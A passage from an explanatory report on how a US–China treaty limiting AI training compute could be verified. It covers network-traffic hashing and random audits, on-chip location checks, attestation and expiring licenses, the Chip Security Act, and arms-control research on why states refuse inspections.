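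An appendix to the draft has a slower schedule. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest ones could take two years. A state that followed the appendix would therefore miss the 120-day deadline. The appendix's schedule seems more realistic because, as the draft acknowledges, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

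### Inspectors, cameras and meters

The draft provides for continuous checks at declared sites, using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and the technical body could re-run some of the work to check the declarations. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

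The main aim is to tell training from inference. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange data much faster than chips that answer users' questions. The technical body could require slow cables between chips, which would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. If the body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

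For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the operator would hand over all the code and give supervised access to the training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country to check suspected undeclared sites. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another state could watch it and search anyone leaving. But the treaty's governing council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either of its first members, the United States or China, could veto an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious weakness in an agreement meant to reassure these two countries about each other. The nuclear test ban treaty gives the inspected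 state no such veto.

### From network traffic to a checked record

Baker and colleagues divide verification at a declared data center into three questions: whether the chips did the work that the operator declared, whether that work complied with the rules, and whether the chips also did anything else. The whole system is only as strong as the weakest of the three answers, because a cheater would exploit that weakness.

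Each of the six layers could help answer all three questions. Functions inside the chips would give the clearest view, but the verifier would have to trust the chips. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence need little new technology and could expose people who tamper with the equipment, but a small, loyal team might evade these methods. The other two layers, network taps and analog sensors, are separate devices that states could add to existing data centers.

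In a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how taps could work between two governments that distrust each other completely. The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Even a tiny change in the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. A check would go like this:

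1. The operator arranges its chips in groups, perhaps a few hundred each, and every group has one outside connection with a tap on it. The tap copies everything that crosses, including users' questions, the model's answers and file transfers.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives an identical copy of what the tap sends.
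3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a list of what each stretch of it contained.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a small, isolated set of computers inside the data center.
5. At least three systems work side by side there, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, repeats the declared computation and compares the results.
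6. If the three agree, they release a minimal answer, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

The operator commits to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will open, much as Russia and the United States had to declare the warheads on every missile at a base before inspectors chose one. If the operator cannot produce the traffic behind a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the operator may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides would have to investigate.

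A computation can also give a different result when repeated, even if the operator reported it honestly. Computers round numbers, and an AI chip may add the same numbers in a different order the second time, which changes the rounding. Cankaya would have operators log the details that determine the order, such as the chip type, the software versions, how they split the model among chips and how many requests they processed together.

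The design suits inference better than training, although the proposed treaties limit training. During inference, the traffic leaving a group of chips is mostly readable text. In a large training run, chips across the whole cluster exchange huge volumes of numbers, so the monitored boundary would have to enclose the entire cluster, or taps would have to sample the much faster connections inside it.

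Baker and colleagues also describe a way to check training without taps. The operator declares its code, data and intermediate results, and the verifier reruns random segments of the training to see whether each result leads to the next. A dishonest operator might be able to invent a false history that passes, and Baker and colleagues list tests to expose such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

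### How many records to check

If a fraction q of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Each check has a chance of 1 − q of landing on an honest record. The chance that all n checks do is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization does about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP, just enough to reach the draft treaty's Strict Threshold, would use about 1% of that. If the operator disguised the run as ordinary inference, about 1% of the month's records would be false. With 100 random checks, the verifier would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false record, and with 300 checks, a 95% chance.

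The number of records at the data center hardly affects how many checks the verifier needs. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site produced a million records or a billion. But the same secret run is a smaller share of a bigger site's work. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, it would be 0.1% of the month's total, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks. Spreading the run over a year would not help the operator if the verifier kept checking at the same monthly rate, because 12 times as many checks over the year would offset the smaller share of false records.

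The formula rests on several assumptions:

- A check exposes every false record it reaches. If it caught only half of them, 300 checks in the 1% example would give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%.
- The operator cannot predict or influence the choice of records.
- Every record stands for a similar amount of computing. An operator that packed the secret run into a few very large records would lower q.
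- All the computing left a record.

If one in a thousand accurate records could not be reproduced because of a technical fault, a verifier making 300 checks would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. One failed check would therefore be weak evidence of cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for such faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

### Work that leaves no record

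An operator could try to run secret work that never crosses a tap. Baker and colleagues would look for it with sensors that show how hard the chips are working. Secret work could make the declared work seem too slow, raise power use above what the declared work needs, or change the pattern of the measurements. To notice this, the verifier has to know how fast an honest operator would have done the declared work and how much power it would have used, but nobody has a reliable method for estimating that.

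Baker and colleagues consider sensors and taps most useful where a small share of undeclared computing is acceptable. Under the draft treaty, even a small share would be unacceptable, because 1% of a large site's monthly capacity is enough to reach the Strict Threshold. More precise monitoring could require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would make undeclared computing easier to hide.

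As another check, Cankaya suggests filling the chips' unused memory with random data and then requesting random pieces of it back. A secret program would have no room to run, but the check would interrupt normal work. Filling the fast memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes.

Secret work is also of little use if the operator cannot get instructions in and results out. Someone might smuggle them past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would use filters, shielding and jamming to keep these hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second, which is much easier than blocking them completely.

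### What works so far

Cankaya calls the paper a working draft, and nobody had built the whole system when it appeared. Several of the parts exist:

| Part | What people have built or tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying network traffic | The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 commercial devices for this in Frankfurt | Proof that simple optical splitters work on the fastest connections between AI chips |
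| Hashing traffic at full speed | Researchers have done it on reprogrammable chips | A commercial product, and an engineering test of taps that check one another |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | Rice University researchers built a device from a programmable network switch | A version with fixed circuits, which would be harder to compromise |
| Repeating a computation exactly | Cankaya reproduced the rounding of a small open model, Qwen3 4B | Speed, because the program is a proof of concept |
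| Telling training from inference | Hausenloy and Li had an AI agent do this from measurements such as power and temperature | Resistance to an operator trying to fool it |
| Filling memory | The engineering firm Amodo Design ran first experiments | Proof that response times show which server holds the data |

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. They let an operator prove mathematically that a model produced a particular output without revealing the model. In the best test that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters.

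Even this slow method could be useful because verifiers check only samples. Cankaya calculates that an operator with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the site's inference was false. Each proof would take more computation for larger models, and nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof.

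In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. They found little or no work under way on most of the problems they listed. The personnel layers could start sooner.

### What the host reveals

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would let each other's inspectors read their training code. The technical body could also ask for copies of the models from monitored runs. The register would show each government how many chips the other had and where they were, which it could use to choose targets for an attack. Baker and colleagues think states could accept sharing these locations, since Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that states could reduce the danger through deterrence and by shielding the sites.

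The draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. It also forbids inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree on one simple, open design for sensors and taps, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions.

Agreeing on a shared device is difficult, though. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's design therefore requires each side to trust only its own computers. The only parts both sides need to inspect are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibers.

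The verifier's taps would handle the host's secrets, and a rigged tap could hide information in the timing or color of its light pulses. The host would prevent this by passing the signal through its own equipment, which would convert the light to electricity and back and send the hashes on at random times. Another splitter would let the verifier confirm that the host had not altered the hashes.

A verifier's computer in the isolated set could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong result. Whether it did so would give the verifier one bit, a yes or a no. To limit this, Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults. Even a few leaked bits can matter when the computers are handling secret models and customers' data.

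### The day the inspectors leave

If a host expelled the inspectors and disconnected the taps, other states would know almost immediately, because the hashes would stop arriving. They would still have the results of past checks and the last chip register, which would be no more than about 90 days old if the host had kept to the schedule.

Once the inspectors were gone, the hashes would be of little immediate use. To protect the host's secrets, Cankaya's design keeps all the traffic, even encrypted copies, in the host's building, so nobody abroad could open another record. But if the host later let the inspectors return, it could not pass off altered records as the originals, because their hashes would not match. The IAEA had no such protection for the centrifuge recordings that Iran kept from 2021. The draft treaty would leave more evidence abroad, since the technical body might hold copies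 of models and must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing, but the host would have given up more of its secrets.

Neither system would record what the chips did after the inspectors left. By the draft's estimates, 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the Strict Threshold in under three hours, and 10,000 could reach it in 28 hours. Its dispute procedure gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so a prohibited run could be over before the first deadline. The Strict Threshold is low enough to provide some margin, because the larger site would still need weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP.

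Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a violation if a host refused to cooperate, as in nuclear nonproliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Cankaya also treats a host's failure to produce a record as a failed check, but leaves open what an investigation would involve. The design assumes a cheater who wants to stay hidden and would be deterred by the risk of discovery, but a host that openly expels inspectors has already accepted that risk.

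Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. They rely on sanctions and export controls for open violations, with sabotage or military strikes against the chips as a last resort. A state could withdraw legally with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters. They concede that such barriers may fail, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

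If inspectors were expelled, the draft would still require operators to switch off chips that nobody can verify. This is one of the few rules that satellites could help enforce, because a large data center gives off heat while it is running.

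## Chips that report on themselves, and what happens when the host state withdraws

If a host expelled the inspectors and kept running its chips, satellites might show this but could not make it stop. One proposal is to build the checks into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is, prove what software it runs, or stop working unless someone renews its license. These functions, which engineers call on-chip mechanisms, need no foreign staff, but the host still has possession of the chips.

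All three functions use digital signatures. The signer holds a private key, a long secret number, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. Nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

### Timing a signal to find a chip

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a computer at a known place, called a landmark server:

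1. The maker puts a different private key in each chip and keeps a list of the public keys.
2. The server sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.
5. Servers in other places do the same, which narrows down the area.

The delay sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = (delay − time to sign) × signal speed / 2

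Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round-trip delay of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometers of the server that queried it. A cautious verifier would use 300,000 kilometers a second, since radio links are faster than fiber, and get 150 kilometers. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the round trip to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds. A relay left in Singapore could not shorten the delay, because the signature would still have to come from the chip.

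The check depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A small computer at the declared site could then respond in place of a chip that was somewhere else.

The method is also imprecise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in, but a treaty monitor needs to know whether the chip is in the declared data center or in a warehouse across town, and timing can't show that. The imprecision is an advantage for a host that fears giving a rival a list of targets.

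Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, already estimates the location of chips in use from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The customer installs it on the servers that hold the chips.

### Signed statements about software

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about itself. In a post introducing Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia describes how its version works:

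1. A program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) and settings.
2. The chip signs them with a key that Nvidia has certified.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on request. A pass shows that a genuine chip is running unaltered firmware, but not whether the chip is training a prohibited model.

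Attestation relies on the maker's reference values as well as the key in the chip. Intel offers a service that can check Nvidia chips with a verifier running on the customer's own premises, but that verifier still gets its reference values from Nvidia. Chinese officials checking American data centers would therefore have to trust an American company to define what an unaltered chip should report, and American officials checking Huawei's chips would have the same problem.

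To report on the computing it does, a chip would have to sign a record of the code it ran. Baker and colleagues list what is still missing, including a way to confirm what code and data a chip holds when its operator is trying to disguise them. States might have to replace chips that are too insecure for this kind of reporting.

As of 2026, Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two latest generations. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not attest it.

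### Licenses that run out

A license could make continued use depend on someone else's approval:

1. The makers build a public key into every chip, and the parties to an agreement hold the matching private key.
2. The key holders sign a license that names one chip and sets a limit, such as a date or a number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature and starts counting toward the limit.
4. The operator asks for a new license before the old one runs out.
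5. If none arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

The operator could carry a license into the building on a memory stick, so the method would also work at military sites that stay off the internet. It relies on keeping the signing key secret outside the host country, since a thief could use it to license any chip. It also relies on a counter inside the chip that nobody can reset and a circuit inside the chip that stops it when the count reaches its limit.

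No AI chip on the market is publicly known to have this function. Nvidia wrote in late 2025, when it announced its monitoring software, that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The nearest design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and could save copies of its memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

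### The day the host cuts the connection

Suppose a host state has 100,000 chips with all three functions. It disconnects them from outside networks, keeps them, and assigns engineers to work on them with a good laboratory and as much time as they need.

| Function | What other states know | What the chips do |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Each chip's rough position at the last check | Keep running, anywhere |
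| Attestation | The firmware at the last check | Keep running, with any software the host can load |
| Expiring licenses | The day the last license runs out | Stop on that day, if the tamper protection holds |

If the chips stopped reporting, the silence would itself be a signal. One silent chip has probably failed, and a damaged cable can cut off a whole region, but an honest host could explain an outage and reconnect. Other states would know that the reports had ended but not what the chips did afterward, much as the IAEA lost its view when Iran took down the agency's cameras. Unlike cameras that have been taken down, chips could keep signing a log while offline, which the host could later hand over to prove its good behavior. The log would be convincing only if nobody had extracted the chips' signing keys.

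A host that wants to hide a violation would do better to keep the replies coming than to go silent. It would try to extract the chips' keys during that time, and then move the chips. Each chip has its own key, so the work grows with the number of chips unless the host finds a flaw they all share.

Current chips offer little protection against a state with a laboratory. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 passed the US government's FIPS 140-3 security tests at Level 2 of four. Level 2 requires a device to show signs of tampering, but only the higher levels require it to react, for example by erasing its keys. Signs of tampering are useful to visiting inspectors, but the visits end when the host state withdraws. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

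Tamper protection can be worth having even if it only delays the host. If defeating it took an hour of skilled work per chip, 100 technicians working 2,000 hours a year would need six months to free all 100,000 chips, though they could free the first 10,000 in two and a half weeks. If the host instead found a firmware flaw it could exploit on every chip, it might need only days. Makers normally fix such flaws with updates, but a host that had withdrawn would refuse them.

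Chips without these functions would keep working. By Nvidia's count, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably about 1% or less of the world's AI computing capacity. Chips that Huawei makes in China would carry a foreign-held license only if China agreed to build one in. If the host in the example also had 20,000 older H100s, it could use them to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days, even with every licensed chip stopped.

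### How much a host can compute before its licenses expire

The run-time formula, turned around, gives the computation left on a license:

computation = N × f × u × time left

With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization and 30 days left, that is 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 10^26 FLOP. The host could expel everyone, cut the network and still finish a run ten times the size of the 10^25 ceiling in one of the proposed treaties. Shorter licenses leave less:

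| Time left on the licenses | Computation still possible | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 12 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 52 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 365 |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 8,760 |

The licenses would have to last less than seven hours to keep the total under 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

A host gains most by withdrawing just after the licenses are renewed. The parties could reduce this advantage by staggering the renewal dates. If equal numbers of 30-day licenses expired each day, the chips would have 15 days left on average whenever the host withdrew, which would halve the computation it could still do, to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster would also shrink daily, making one long training run harder.

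A cap on operations limits total computation however heavily the chips are used, unlike a 30-day license. A chip at 40% utilization does about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so for 100,000 chips, a cap of 10^21 each and a 30-day license both allow about 10^26. If the host raised utilization to 80%, the license would allow 2 × 10^26, but the cap would still allow only 10^26. A cap is also easier on honest users whose chips are often idle, because their allowance lasts longer. But a host can save up allowance on idle chips for the day it withdraws. Holding 100,000 chips to 10^24 FLOP would require a cap of 10^19 per chip, which a chip at 40% utilization uses up in seven hours. Answering customers' questions would use it up too, since a simple counter counts inference and training alike.

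Sending the licenses costs almost nothing, since hourly renewals for 100,000 chips come to about 28 messages a second. The burden on honest users would be their dependence on the issuer. If a server failure or a broken cable cut off renewals for longer than the time left on the licenses, the whole data center would stop. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site for 100,000 H100-equivalents costs about $3.8 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $2 million for every idle day, not counting lost customers.

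The issuer could protect users by renewing licenses early. If the operator renews a seven-day license every day, there are six days to repair a fault, but a withdrawing host also keeps at least six days of computing, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Whatever the license's term or cap, each day allowed for an honest user to make repairs also gives a withdrawing host a day of computing.

### The Chip Security Act

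US lawmakers have pursued a much milder requirement. The Chip Security Act, which members introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling to China. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a version in June that gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the kinds of mechanism that would count:

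- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are
- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls them
- location checks by timing signals to a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

Any one of these would be enough, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, which examines the text a House committee passed. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move things before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors learned long ago to avoid this problem.

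Whether the bill leads toward an off switch depends on the version. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the requirements as a source of new security weaknesses, noted that the bill also required the government to study further mechanisms, which could include checks on a chip's workload, reduced performance or a kill switch. Supporters at the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, respond by citing a clause in the bill that bars reading it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." An expiring license is such a mechanism, so the act would support location checks, and perhaps attestation, but could not serve as the legal basis for requiring licenses.

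The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this. The bill was still not law on December 5. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

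### Nvidia's change of course

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A few months later it announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install.

The industry also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

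On November 30, under pressure over chips that had reached China, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. It gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the Commerce Department uses the software's records in audits. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that it would gladly install the software if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

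This is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, because the software only reads data and cannot change how a GPU works. If the host state withdrew, the software would behave like the location checks in the table. A customer that uninstalled it might lose future deliveries, but its existing chips would keep running.

### China's questions about backdoors

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways to bypass a device's normal security) in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding such features, according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

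In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, but the ban on American chips was never complete. In January 2026 Beijing let three of its largest technology companies buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. By December Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China under license, according to Faisal. It had also told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter.

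It is hard to tell how much of this was fear of backdoors. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips, and a security warning helps with that. The January decision suggests Beijing will accept some risk when it needs the computing power. But Nvidia says the H200 has no off switch, so the purchase does not show that China would accept a chip with one.

### Who could refuse to renew

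The argument for licenses is that they are the only mechanism on a chip that still has an effect after the host state cuts the network. Verification could also replace some export bans. Baker and colleagues suggest that American companies might be able to sell more chips abroad if governments could check how buyers use them. A country with no other supplier might agree to such checks, as the reseller's customers in Malaysia seem ready to do.

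The same feature is a threat to a rival, because whoever signs the licenses could stop its hospitals, banks and military systems by withholding a signature, in a war or even a trade dispute. China has reason to take this seriously, since another of the bills that Scott approved would make companies such as ASML get American permission before servicing certain chipmaking machines in China. The host would also have to believe that the chip contains no hidden function alongside the license one. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem.

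They propose that any enforcement through the hardware should need the approval of several parties. This is simple if enforcement means sending a command to stop, but a host that has cut the network will never receive the command. Only a license that runs out works offline, and there the parties have to approve continued running, so a refusal to sign is itself the enforcement. The effect depends on how many signatures a license needs:

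| Signatures needed | Who can stop the host's chips | Who can keep them running during a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One of two (host or rival) | Nobody without the host | The host alone |
| Both host and rival | The rival alone | Nobody without the rival |
| Two of three (host, rival, third party) | The rival and the third party together | The host with the third party's help |

If a chip's license needs only one of the two countries' signatures, the host can sign for itself and the license is useless. If it needs both, the rival can shut off the chip by refusing to sign, which is what the host feared. Requiring two signatures out of three is the only workable arrangement here, and it depends on a third party that both Washington and Beijing trust and neither can pressure. Under an equal agreement, American chips would need the same licenses, so the US government would have to accept that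 China and the third party could together shut down data centers in Virginia.

A milder penalty might be easier to agree on. When a license ran out, the chip could keep working but lose its fast connections to all except a small group of other chips. Scher and Thiergart give a group of 128 as an example. As with the slow cables in the draft treaty, the host could still run its existing models, including any its hospitals and banks relied on, but could not easily train a large new one. A rival would gain less by maliciously refusing to renew the license, and the host would have less to fear. But the host's engineers would still have the chips, and defeating the limit would take the same kind of tampering as defeating a full stop.

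## What refused access tells other states

When a state turns inspectors away, other governments have to judge whether it is cheating. A cheating state has an obvious reason to keep inspectors out, but an honest state may have a good reason too. If many honest states would refuse, a refusal is only weak evidence of cheating.

### Why an honest state might refuse

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to arm less, even though arms races are expensive for everyone and a state could prove that it was keeping to a limit by letting its rival inspect it. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because enough inspectors would remove it.

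Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. They call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also sees how the base is defended. If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give, the two cannot agree. In their mathematical model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring that supported a deal, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

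Britain between the world wars is an example of an honest state with something to hide. It opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Under the Locarno Treaty it had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise.

Iraq's refusals had worse consequences. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at certain sites. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the obstructed visits were to his palaces or to sites of the Special Security Office.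 That office had hidden the weapons programs and also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate how the programs were hidden without learning how he was protected.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. In 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from assumptions, that Iraq was still pursuing them. The agencies knew Iraq was good at concealment, so they did not treat the lack of direct evidence as a reason for doubt. The United States invaded the following year and found no such weapons.

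But Iraq had concealed most of its biological program for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended. American suspicion was reasonable, even though the conclusion was wrong.

### Silos, fermenters and data centers

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) identifies two properties of a technology that affect how much an inspection gives away. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated, a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

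Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by these properties. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Examples | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970, the first satellites | 2 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | Many uses | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles | 16 | Many agreements, which relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
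| Hard to tell apart | Few uses | Nuclear and chemical technology | 6 | Agreements in half the cases, with close inspection of nuclear sites |
| Hard to tell apart | Many uses | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology | 5 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with major verification problems |

Nuclear technology shows why both properties matter. Outsiders must enter an enrichment plant to learn what it is producing, but an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

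Satellites were a harder case because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict antisatellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it did not belong there. By 1984 satellites supported much of the American military, and the Reagan administration told Congress that year that the inspections needed for a ban could reveal too much.

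The pattern is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the categories themselves, knowing how the negotiations had ended, and only five cases fall into the worst group.

Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and its plant may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons. A large training cluster is hard to hide, like a silo, but it may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the military at once.

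Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They put AI in the worst group, which they call the "dead zone", and expect efforts to control it to fail. They argue that inspectors would need access to an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it is military or civilian, and that states would refuse because the same algorithms are going into everything else.

The study's argument is convincing for a ban on military AI but weaker for a limit on training. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would apply to military and commercial models alike, so inspectors would need to find out only how much computing a training run used, not which kind of model it produced. The study also excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only enhance other weapons, so its forecast for AI extrapolates from technologies of a different kind.

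Two uses of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos while the space rockets still stood on open pads, and Washington dropped its demand for inspections. One draft AI treaty would let inspectors require slow cables between chips, which could deliberately create a similar difference between training and inference.

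Changes like these would not make AI computing less integrated. An inspector inside a data center could still encounter as many unrelated secrets as one inside a biotechnology plant.

### How much a refusal proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what these motives do to the meaning of a refusal:

chance of cheating after a refusal = (c × r) / (c × r + (1 − c) × h)

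Let c be the share of states that cheat, r the share of cheaters that refuse access, and h the share of honest states that refuse. Nobody has measured these shares, so the figures that follow are illustrations.

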